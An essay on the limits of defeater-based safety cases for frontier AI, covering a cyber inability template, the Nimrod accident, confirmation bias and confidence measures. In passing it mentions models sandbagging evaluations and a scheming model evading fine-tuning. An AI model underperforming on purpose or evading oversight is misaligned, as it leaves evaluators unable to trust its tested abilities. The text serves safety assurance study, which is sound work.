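# Limits of Defeater-Based Reasoning in Frontier AI Safety Cases

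## What are defeaters, and how do safety cases for frontier AI use them?

A safety case is an organized argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that people can use a system for a particular purpose with acceptably low risk. The developer of a nuclear plant, an aircraft or an AI model writes one before a major decision, such as whether to deploy the system. A reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A list of tests passed or good practices followed is not enough, because a safety case must also explain why they show that the risk is acceptable.

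A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning in a safety case. In several methods, safety engineers build confidence in a case by listing defeaters and dealing with them one at a time. Researchers are now trying these methods on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

Safety cases began in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulators elsewhere had mostly relied on design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that such rules did not push developers to think through the safety of the whole system. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s. Today's notations, which arrange claims in a tree with evidence at the bottom, came in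 the 1990s.

AI companies took up safety cases around 2024, and as of late 2026 they use them unevenly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case once a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", a level of ability at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that frontier developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause particular catastrophes, and commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI wants any frontier reinforcement-learning run to continue only if it has structured safety documentation, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) still describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) writes partial "sketches" of safety cases,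 which its alignment team uses to find gaps in current research. The institute believes that nobody can yet build a full case for models much more advanced than today's.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety assurance, object that most of this work starts too late. An aircraft maker argues from decisions it made throughout design and construction, while the typical AI safety case justifies releasing a finished model by the tests it passed. OpenAI's interest in safety cases for training runs partly answers the objection, though the company is still writing the framework for them.

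### The cyber inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most fully worked public example. It presents an inability argument: the AI system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm through cyberattacks, even without safeguards.

A claim is a statement about the world that can be true or false. The top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split it into one claim about conventional attacks and another about novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, a person with technical skills but no security training uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model cannot raise this person to the next tier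 of attacker, the "Cybersecurity Apprentice".

Evaluators can't test an AI model's attacks on a working power grid, so they use capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks. In these, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The evidence at the bottom of the safety case's argument tree is that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks because they think a model that can't carry those out is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

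In this notation, "argument" means only the link between one level of the tree and the next. Some arguments break a claim into parts, and these hold only if the parts cover the whole claim. Others replace a claim, such as "the model cannot help with a real attack", with a similar one that is easier to test, such as "the model fails the challenges". These hold only if the two claims really are alike. The template states such conditions as separate side claims.

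The example quickly became outdated. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models moved from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to tasks in 2025 that typically require at least ten years of experience. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that with suitable tools it can find and exploit new flaws in well-defended systems without a human steering each step. The apprentice argument cannot be used for a model like that, but inability arguments are still important for less capable models. Google, for example, accepts the risk of any model below its thresholds on the ground that it should not have the abilities needed to cause severe harm.

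### Three kinds of defeater

The cyber argument is what philosophers call defeasible, meaning that its premises give good support to its conclusion but further information can overturn it. Stephen Toulmin described everyday argument this way in 1958. John Pollock later distinguished reasons to think a conclusion is false from reasons to think it does not follow, and Henry Prakken added reasons to think a premise is false. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) brought all three kinds into the study of assurance cases, which include safety cases but can argue for any property. They write the basic form as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S, T and so on are defeaters. They include the dots because, in their view, nobody ever knows the whole list.

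Suppose investigators trace an intrusion at a water company to someone with no security training who needed the AI model's help to find and exploit the flaw. This finding would be a rebutting defeater because, if it is correct, the claim is false regardless of the test scores.

Suppose instead that nobody has seen such an attack, but a security engineer doubts that the challenges resemble one. Adding up scores on separate challenges may miss how skills combine in a real intrusion, a concern that Goemans and colleagues raise themselves. This doubt is an undercutting defeater because it breaks the inference from the score to the claim. The AI model may still be harmless, but its low score is no longer a reason to think so.

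An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the evaluators may have written weak prompts, given the AI model no tools and never fine-tuned it for the task, so that the score reflects their effort more than the model's ability. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goodenough and colleagues give examples that apply to any test, such as a faulty method for judging success or results from a different version of the system.

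Whether a defeater is undercutting or undermining depends on how the developer wrote the argument. The premise "The model scored below the baseline" stays true even if the evaluators tested the model poorly. Poor testing makes a premise false only if the case also claims that the testing was thorough, as the cyber template does. Bloomfield and Rushby treat both kinds of defeater as undercutting.

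In practice, a defeater's label matters less than its effect once it is found to be correct, or "sustained". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's method to the cyber template. Under that method, a sustained defeater leaves the part of the argument it attacks either false or unsupported. If that part is a claim, everything above it also becomes unsupported, including the top-level claim. A defeater that nobody can settle also leaves its target unsupported, so an open question counts against the developer.

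### What can happen to a defeater

Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters and suggest remedies for several, but they leave it to whoever writes a real case to resolve them. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely each defeater was to be sustained. They had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini play experts from different fields and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. Seven of the defeaters received estimates between 62% and 73%, while the eighth, that a scheming model could get past fine-tuning, received 19%. Although estimates from a small 2024 model are weak evidence, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of the doubts, the defeaters should not be treated as formalities.

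The most satisfying outcome is refutation, where evidence shows that the doubt is mistaken. For example, one might doubt whether the apprentice baseline corresponds to any real difference in skill. To test this, evaluators can give non-experts and apprentices the same challenges, with only internet search to help, and see whether the scores separate the two groups. Goemans and colleagues consider such experiments the ideal method but caution that volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers, which can leave the refutation itself open to doubt.

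A developer can also change the system. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release and on a plan for taking the model offline. One listed defeater is that monitoring may come too late for an openly released model, because anyone can copy it and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers removes this doubt. Changing the system works less well against doubts about conventional attacks, where the claim has to hold without safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking requests may make the deployment safer, but the developer is then arguing that the model cannot do the harm given its safeguards. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument, and it has its own defeaters.

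The developer can instead narrow the claim. Another defeater on the list is that a hostile state may hold private collections of software vulnerabilities and use them to train the model further than the evaluators could. The developer might respond by claiming only that the model gives no dangerous help to attackers without such data. This removes the defeater, but the safety case no longer offers any assurance about hostile states, and the threat from them is unchanged. Barrett and colleagues describe a numerical version, in which "no cyber risk" becomes a stated probability of harm above a stated size. A claim may also need narrowing because it is broader than the reasoning that supports it, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers found such a claim in that safety case.

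A residual doubt is a defeater that the developer has not removed and whose risk it assesses and accepts. Barrett and colleagues imagine a developer who promises to detect any novel type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, which requires monitoring that detects the attack within one day. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw for long periods before anyone notices, so the doubt that monitoring will always be this fast is probably correct. If the doubt is serious, the safety case fails. For the sake of the example, they treat it as minor and assume that monitoring will catch every attack, though sometimes late. Bloomfield and Rushby's procedure is then to weigh the rest of the evidence without the doubt and decide separately whether the risk from late detection is acceptable.

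The second decision is difficult because accepting the risk means estimating how much damage a late discovery would allow from an attack that, by definition, nobody has foreseen. Barrett and colleagues think this problem may be common in frontier AI. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, but do not work out what an argument based on resilience would look like.

### Three ways to fail

A finished safety case may have a wrong conclusion even when every listed doubt is marked as refuted, removed or accepted. This can happen in three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

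People may not look hard for reasons to doubt a safety case. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to pick challenges on which the model does badly, and to stop asking questions once it scores low. Confirmation bias, the tendency of people to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what they already believe, can produce the same result without any dishonesty. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticized safety cases on these grounds, and the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 illustrated the problem. Barrett and colleagues want challengers inside and outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws.

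People may also identify the right doubt and wrongly dismiss it. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues judged that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. A developer that reused this judgement in a 2026 safety case without rechecking it would be dismissing a doubt about a new model based on a judgement about older ones. To address such mistakes, *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that whoever dismisses a defeater should record the rationale and the assumptions behind it, so that reviewers can reopen the question when circumstances change. Without that record, the mistake is hard for outsiders to see, and a confidence measure that counts eliminated doubts, such as the one Goodenough and colleagues propose, rises just as it would if the doubt had been soundly refuted.

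Finally, everyone may overlook the doubt that matters. An unidentified defeater is a sustained defeater missing from the list, and a list is complete only if no such defeater exists. Bloomfield and Rushby require a justified conclusion to be indefeasible, meaning secure against any new information, and a safety case cannot meet that standard while such gaps may exist. The cyber template includes claims of completeness, for example that weak testing and sandbagging are the only important ways for a test to understate a model's ability. Goemans and colleagues openly leave that claim as an assumption without evidence. Their template also measures whether a model makes attackers more skilled. A model that let existing criminals run many times more attacks, but no cleverer ones, could stay below the apprentice baseline on every challenge. None of the eight listed defeaters covers this possibility,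 which appears only among the paper's suggestions for further research.

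## Do safety cases lead people to confirm what they already believe?

A company that writes a safety case usually knows which answer it wants. Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the task creates a problem even for honest engineers, because they start with the conclusion and then look for support.

She first argues that evidence of safety is easy to find, because even dangerous systems work normally most of the time. A study of past incidents alone could have rated the space shuttle Challenger safe the day before it broke up in 1986, or the Piper Alpha oil platform safe the day before it burned in 1988. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* takes both examples from the official review of the Nimrod accident.

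People whose goal is to show safety tend to notice reassuring evidence first and to read ambiguous results in its favor. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that people who have adopted an opinion neglect or explain away the cases against it, even when those cases are more numerous. If an AI model fails 18 of 20 hacking challenges, an evaluator who hopes to show that the model is harmless may sincerely attribute the two successes to luck, or to solutions that the model saw in training, while an evaluator who hopes to show that it is dangerous may just as sincerely attribute the 18 failures to poor prompts.

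A reviewer might correct the first evaluator, but Leveson expects reviewers to adopt the frame of whoever wrote the case. A reviewer who receives a tree of claims will tend to check whether each piece of evidence supports the claim above it, and that check doesn't cover dangers missing from the tree.

Leveson concludes that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. STPA, her own method of hazard analysis, takes a similar approach. Engineers who do this will still be biased, since people who set out to refute a claim favor evidence against it. But that bias may delay a safe system, whereas a bias toward finding the system safe may lead to deaths.

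This argument is about the goal a company sets its engineers, not about diagrams or paperwork. A company could therefore accept all of it and still write safety cases, as long as someone had the job of attacking them.

### The Nimrod accident

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calls it the biggest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

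The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team produced the Nimrod's safety case between April 2001 and March 2005, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. In Haddon-Cave's view, this assumption turned the work into a paperwork exercise.

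A duct carrying hot air ran through a compartment beside a fuel tank, and the Nimrod's hazard log listed the risk of fire there as Hazard H73. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the hazard was handled. BAE Systems left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards, 40% were still open and 30% had no classification. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately kept from the ministry how many hazards were open or unclassified. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable".

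The reasoning in the safety case had errors that a visit to the aircraft could have exposed. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, describes them. According to the safety case, the compartment had a system to detect and suppress fires, but there was none. The duct was supposed to carry hot air only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. The insulation on the ducts had gaps. The safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft were having a leak every fortnight. The journalist Elizabeth Clifford-Marsh reported that Baber, who had led the ministry's project team, later said the team had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher. A higher grade would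 have required further action.

These were all bad answers to a doubt that somebody had already written down. But Haddon-Cave judged that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refueling, through a valve just in front of the compartment, and nobody had listed that route. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could spill from the valve and seep back into the aircraft further along. So people wrongly dismissed one defeater in the Nimrod safety case and left out another that they could have found in the maintenance record.

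Only part of this looks like confirmation bias. BAE Systems' staff concealed hazards that they knew were open, and bias can't have affected how an adviser interpreted a report that the adviser didn't read. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of upheaval at the ministry, whose logistics organization was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. The best evidence of bias comes from November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The safety case was still unfinished, and Haddon-Cave thought that the rupture should have been a "wake up call". Yet according to Human Factors 101, the ministry tended to treat such incidents as one-offs, and nobody considered what this one implied for the safety case. Such incidents are easier to dismiss if one already believes that the aircraft is safe.

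### "Risk Cases"

The Nimrod accident can support two lessons about safety cases. MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time making the system safe. It cites the Nimrod report as finding that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident, which suggests that an organization might be safer without them. The report's own summary gives a narrower account, in which the safety case was the best opportunity to catch the design flaws and the people responsible wasted it. That account implies that organizations need better safety cases.

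Haddon-Cave chose to reform safety cases. He wanted the ministry to write them in-house, keep them short and call them "Risk Cases". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him as wanting to remind people that these documents are about "managing risk, not assuming safety". He had complained that people write safety cases to argue that an aircraft is safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe, so the cases tend to become self-fulfilling prophecies. Leveson's diagnosis is similar, and the paper treats her criticisms as an echo of his.

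The new name did not catch on, and the Military Aviation Authority still uses the term "Air System Safety Cases". The name probably matters less than his demand for input from air and ground crews, since a mechanic who had worked in the compartment might have corrected the claim about the fire-suppression system, which no change of title would have done. Staff at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed, and the complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

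### Can a regulator supply the doubt?

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson gives the regulator's response to Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. He was partly defending his own work, since he had helped to develop Britain's safety case rules for offshore oil and had been the main designer of Australia's offshore safety authority. He objects that Leveson gives no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. But his data start in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect, so they cannot show whether accidents became more or less common when companies began writing safety cases. He accepts that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for such figures to prove much.

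Wilkinson largely agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias. He writes that this is why the British and Australian systems put so much emphasis on a regulator who rigorously challenges the safety case, a role he thinks her paper neglects. He adds that fixed rules have the same problem, because they also imply that whoever follows them will be safe. Leveson had cited the American nuclear submarine program, which relies on prescribed measures, as a good example. Wilkinson replies that rules work there because one organization runs a small number of similar boats, while offshore platforms differ widely and their technology keeps changing. Frontier AI is much more like the platforms in this respect, so anyone who wants to replace AI safety cases with a checklist has to explain how the checklist would keep up with the technology.

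Wilkinson's faith in the reviewer is harder to share after Nimrod. QinetiQ was supposed to be the independent check, but it approved reports it had not read. Wilkinson would answer that the Nimrod arrangement was a badly flawed version of the system. That is true, but it means the protection depends on a reviewer with the skill to criticize the argument and the power to reject it. Such reviewers may be scarce. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose list of "traps" the Military Aviation Authority summarizes, warned that organizations recognize the need for people who can write safety cases but often overlook the need for people who can critique them. A former railway inspector similarly complained that audits focus on paperwork and seldom examine whether the safety case itself is adequate. In frontier AI, Wilkinson's reply is even weaker wherever the company that writes the case also decides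 whether to accept it.

### Is "confirmation bias" the right name?

In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin (2014) doubted that "confirmation bias" was the right term. He took Leveson to be claiming that people wrongly conclude that a system is safe more often under a safety case regime than under one in which developers apply a checklist of specific protective measures. He accepted that this might be true in the American oil industry. But he argued that critics who explain it by bias must state what the supposedly biased people believed, what they themselves believe, and what intellectual environment they are assuming, and that they often leave out at least two of these.

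Ladkin also said that critics of an argument are almost always right, because nearly every argument has holes. But some systems with flawed arguments are still acceptably safe, so a bad argument doesn't show that the system is dangerous. This matters for any method built on defeaters, because such holes undercut the argument without rebutting its conclusion.

Derek Jones (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, replied that a bias does not go away when the belief turns out to be true. His example was a flock of turkeys that trust the farmer because he has always fed them. Jones wrote that all of them suffer from confirmation bias, including the one that gets a pardon. Ladkin disagreed, arguing that if the farmer likes the turkeys and they all live to old age, they have made a successful induction from experience.

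Jones's position seems stronger for safety cases. A reviewer has to judge the reasoning before anyone knows how the system will turn out, so the useful question is whether the developers would have noticed if it had been dangerous. Like the turkeys' evidence, the Nimrod team's 30 years of flights would have been the same whether or not a fire was coming. Still, Ladkin's demand is fair. Unless critics can point to a stated belief and some evidence that people ignored or misread, "confirmation bias" can become a label for any conclusion they dislike.

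### What has anyone tested?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work at York, where much of the theory of safety cases began, give the most even-handed assessment in *Safety Cases*. They consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, but find some other criticisms easy to reject, such as the complaint that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development. They also criticise their own side, calling the evidence that safety cases improve safety poor. The main study of effectiveness relied on a literature review and on interviews in which practitioners reported on their own methods. Almost nobody has checked whether companies would improve safety more by spending the same money on other safety work.

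Habli and colleagues sketch the kind of study that could help. For a piece of aircraft software, researchers would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. They would first check whether the engineers understood the hazards better, and then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues admit that this would be expensive and need industry's cooperation. Such a study would be poorly suited to frontier AI, since a developer is likely to replace its model several times within five years.

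One of their hypotheses is relevant to AI, though. It is that a clearer, more rigorous argument would make very little difference for ordinary wheel-braking software but would reduce accidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. If that is right, structured arguments help most with unfamiliar systems. Reviewers also have the least experience with these systems to help them notice when an argument has gone wrong.

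*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation people use to write a safety case influences the structure of the argument. Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, later cited the experiment as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing the tree of claims, leads to confirmation bias. The experiment concerned the structure of arguments, so it does not show that a different notation makes people miss fewer dangers.

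The experience of Hobbs's company, QNX, comes closer to a test of Leveson's advice. Hobbs (2019) reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that QNX prepared assurance cases for its operating system in six different years between 2010 and 2016. Each time, it wrote the argument in Goal Structuring Notation for the auditors, who were satisfied, and as a network of probabilities for its own engineers. In 2018 it adopted eliminative argumentation, the defeater-based method of Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, which required the engineers to record every reason to think the system unsafe. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier rounds had missed. They could fix some at once, but others needed slower changes, for which the company filed thirteen requests with its certification body.

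One problem involved automatic checks for errors in code, whose results QNX required programmers to publish whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years the safety team had asked whether programmers followed this rule, and both their answers and a sample of past reviews indicated that they did. In 2018 the team instead asked whether anyone could remember a time when someone hadn't followed it. Some programmers said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the new version did not always come with new results. This had bothered them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

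Another doubt resembles the one about proxy tasks in the cyber template. QNX injects faults into the core of its operating system to test how the system responds. The engineers asked whether these faults were like the random errors that occur in real use, found that they were not truly representative, and began making the tests more realistic.

This evidence is limited because Hobbs describes one product at his own company, with no comparison group, and the engineers in 2018 had six earlier cases to build on. He notes that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes. But audits had not found them in six rounds of professional work that outside auditors accepted, which should worry anyone who relies on a reviewer to raise doubts.

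The programmers' story also suggests that bias was only part of the problem. They had noticed the gap and drawn the right conclusion, but nobody had asked them a question that would have brought it out. The people who maintained the Nimrod also knew about its fuel leaks. If staff already know much of what safety cases miss, then asking them for counterexamples is an easy remedy, and it works whether or not the people writing the case are biased.

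### Setting one bias against another

At QNX the same engineers built the argument and attacked it. Barrett and colleagues propose dividing these jobs for frontier AI. The developers argue that the system is safe, opponents argue that it is not, and each side's bias offsets the other's. An opponent with no product to release has less reason to stop looking once the test scores are low. Outsiders can also see problems that insiders have stopped noticing. For example, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case found a claim broader than its support.

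The two biases will offset each other only if the opponents can learn roughly what the developers know. A developer knows which tests it ran and dropped, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and which results surprised its staff. Opponents who see just the finished safety case can attack only what the developer chose to include. Opponents also need the time and motivation to investigate, since QinetiQ had the right to ask for more and did not use it.

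Someone then has to decide who is right, and a compromise between the two sides won't settle that. If Ladkin is correct that critics can nearly always find holes, the number of objections is a poor measure of how dangerous the system is. A developer could answer thirty easy objections and present the total as a sign of rigor. The judge has to identify the objections that would change the decision, and a judge who works for the developer may reintroduce the bias that the opponents were meant to correct.

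The method works worst when both sides overlook the same problem. BAE Systems, the ministry and QinetiQ all assumed the Nimrod was safe. An opponent from the same circle might have successfully challenged the figure for leaking couplings and the gaps in the insulation without mentioning the valve. Barrett and colleagues' trial is an extreme case of this risk, because its 50 simulated experts were all instances of one model and could easily have overlooked the same things. With the cyber template, the two sides could argue at length over the apprentice baseline without ever discussing the number of attacks.

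## If every identified doubt is removed, how confident should one be?

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein measure confidence in a claim by counting the doubts removed. If engineers have identified n reasons to doubt the claim (defeaters) and removed i of them, their confidence is i|n, read as "i out of n". They have no confidence at 0|n, before they have removed any doubts, and total confidence at n|n, when they have removed every doubt they identified.

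In eliminative argumentation, engineers start from a claim and keep asking what could be wrong with it and with whatever supports it. One example is the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. A design review found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors. But the reviewers may have looked at an old design or followed a poor procedure. The logs may be inaccurate, or they may cover too few trials, unusual users or unusual conditions. The engineers have answered the first four of these six doubts, so their confidence is 4|6.

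Goodenough and colleagues call i|n, meaning that i of n identified doubts have been removed, a "Baconian probability", after Francis Bacon, who thought that a theory gains support when people refute the reasons it might be false. To show how it differs from an ordinary probability, they imagine a program with four blocks of code, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an obvious error. Before anyone runs a test, the chance that the program has no such error is 99.6%, but the Baconian confidence is 0|4. A test that runs three of the blocks successfully raises the probability only to 99.9%, while the Baconian confidence rises to 3|4. They prefer the Baconian count because it shows what the test achieved.

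### Why a short list scores well

A developer that lists three doubts and removes them all has total confidence, 3|3. Another that lists a hundred and removes 97 has only 97|100, although it has probably learned far more about its system. Similarly, if a team at 10|10 thinks of an eleventh doubt, its score drops to 10|11, although the system is the same and the team now understands it better. A team that cares about its score therefore has a reason to stop looking for doubts, and a team that searched badly by accident will look just as good as one that searched well.

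Goodenough and colleagues know that the scores can mislead. In the four-block program, the same test gives 3|4 if the engineers count blocks and 1|2 if they count paths through the code, with one doubt left either way. They therefore warn against directly comparing scores for different arguments and advise paying more attention to the remaining doubts than to the total. This advice is sensible for deciding what to work on next, but it does not help with the two developers, since 3|3 leaves no doubts and 97|100 leaves three.

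In the keypad example, they also list the possibility that some design errors have gone unidentified as a defeater. They admit that newcomers find it "disturbing" that people can always think of more doubts. They reply that in any safety work people decide at some point that they have considered enough, and that writing the doubts down lets others review this decision.

That is a fair reason to keep a list, but a weaker defense of the score. The possibility that the list is incomplete counts as one doubt among n, weighted the same as the possibility that somebody kept the logs badly. Removing that doubt also takes a different kind of evidence, about how well people searched. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". People can lack doubts because they investigated thoroughly or because they never thought of any, and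 in either case they can report a score of n|n.

In the NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) compares the count with the idea it came from. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the notation to grade scientific hypotheses, such as von Frisch's hypothesis that bees can tell colors apart. Von Frisch checked whether bees would return to sugar on a blue card, then varied the shape, the smell and so on, in case the bees were relying on those instead. In Cohen's scheme, scientists order such variations, starting with those most likely to expose a false hypothesis, and each test includes all the earlier variations. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has therefore passed the first three, and has more support than one that stopped at the third. Cohen insisted that these grades were ranks, like places in a race, and could not be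 meaningfully added.

Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering and counted the doubts removed. Graydon illustrates the problem with two doubts about a software test report. The engineers may have tested the wrong version of the software, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. The second doubt is close to absurd, but removing it raises the score as much as removing the first, so a weaker argument can score higher. Goodenough and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection by saying that developers would leave trivial doubts off the list. Graydon responds that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts. He concludes that nobody has shown the measure to be valid and that it needs a new name, though he allows that testing might show it to be useful.

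Cohen's scheme, unlike the count, also relies on a list of variations shared by a whole field of science, and each item on the list has overturned at least one hypothesis before. A biologist who forgot to vary the smell would not get a better grade, because other biologists would notice the missing test. In a safety case, the developer usually writes the list it is then graded on.

### The missing premise

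The argument "all the listed defeaters are false, so the claim is true" is invalid, but adding the premise that the list is complete makes it valid. If the claim were false, whatever made it false would be a sustained defeater, and a complete list would include it. Since every defeater on the list is false, the claim must be true. Without the added premise, the argument shows only that nobody has found anything wrong with the claim.

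*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses the example of an electrician who has installed a light. To show by elimination that the light is fine, the electrician tries to refute the claim that it is faulty by showing that the bulb, switch and wiring all work. This refutes the claim only if nothing else can go wrong, which the argument must establish in a separate side claim. A reviewer then challenges the side claim by pointing out that a bulb that works today may soon wear out, a possibility that the electrician's checks, though correct, did not cover.

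The same gap appears in probabilities. Let D₁ to Dₙ stand for the listed defeaters being correct, and U for the existence of at least one unidentified defeater. If the claim is false, then at least one of these must hold, so

P(claim is false) ≤ P(D₁) + P(D₂) + … + P(Dₙ) + P(U).

This is an upper limit. The true figure may be lower, partly because an undercutting defeater can be correct while the claim is still true. Suppose ten listed doubts each have a 1% chance of being correct and P(U) is 30%. The limit is then 40%. If the developer removes all ten doubts completely, the limit falls to 30%, and no further work on those ten can lower it.

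Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, derive a similar limit. They add up the chances that the argument has gaps, that its evidence is faulty, and that its reasoning steps do not apply. Their formula has no term for U because they assume at that point that the developer has correctly identified all the residual doubts.

### What is it worth to search and find nothing?

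A developer can lower P(U) by searching for defeaters, and a better search lowers it further. In an invented example, 30 of 100 similar safety cases have an unidentified defeater, so P(U) starts at 30%. We assume the searchers never raise a false alarm.

If the searchers would catch such a defeater 80% of the time, they find it in 24 of the 30 flawed cases. They find nothing in 76 cases, of which six are flawed, so P(U) after an empty search is about 8%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, they find it in six of the flawed cases. They find nothing in 94 cases, of which 24 are flawed, so P(U) is still about 26%.

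Both groups of searchers could report the same list, with every doubt removed and a score of n|n, even though their catch rates differ. The score does not include the catch rate, which confirmation bias lowers without leaving any trace on the list.

Several weak searches can together match a strong one, but it takes many of them. If each search has an independent 20% chance of finding a defeater, about seven are needed to match a single search with an 80% chance. Repeat searches by the same people, or by others with the same training, are unlikely to be independent because they are likely to miss the same things.

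A search that does find something is harder to interpret. Once the engineers fix the problem, their score returns to n|n. But the discovery shows that the searchers can find problems, and also that the case had more wrong with it than people thought. The twenty or so problems that QNX found in 2018 are a good reason to trust its new method more than the old one, but also a reason to wonder what the next round would find.

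The starting figure of 30% has to come from experience of how often similar safety cases have missed something, because the list cannot supply it either. Frontier AI developers have little such experience.

### Does a positive argument close the gap?

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, the developer builds a positive argument from evidence up to the top-level claim and uses defeaters to test it. Bloomfield and Rushby do not want a safety case to rest on eliminating doubts. One of their colleagues says that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". A refuted defeater stays in the file only as a comment for later readers.

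This fixes one weakness of counting. A developer that has refuted ten objections to a claim, but has no evidence for it, would score 10|10, but in Assurance 2.0 the claim would be "unsupported". Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to ask how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the cyber template, a low score on the hacking challenges is weak evidence if a dangerous model given poor prompts would probably have scored just as low.

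Positive evidence can also count against flaws that nobody has thought of. A long run without failure under realistic conditions is some evidence against every flaw that such use would have exposed. Bloomfield and Rushby use this to explain why airliners are so safe even though nobody can be certain that a new design has no dangerous faults. Suppose the assurance work justifies 90% confidence that an aircraft type has no fault that could cause a critical failure. Then the chance that the fleet never has such a failure is at least 90%, however long it flies. Regulators can rely on experience to cover the remaining 10%, where such a fault may exist. Test flights justify the first months of service with a few aircraft, and if those months go well, they justify more flying with a larger fleet.

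A safety case can tolerate some chance of an unidentified defeater when use begins on a small scale and people report and repair faults quickly. This approach helps less if the first failure could be catastrophic, or if the developer replaces the system before gaining much experience with it. It also fails when normal use would not expose the flaw, as happened during the Nimrod's 30 years of flights.

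A positive argument still depends on the completeness premise wherever it works through a list. Most safety cases have a step that does this for hazards, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that nobody can know whether the list includes every hazard. They write that the argument at that step is really that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". The advantage of their method is that it states the premise as a side claim, where a reviewer can see it and demand evidence for it.

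### "We cannot imagine any"
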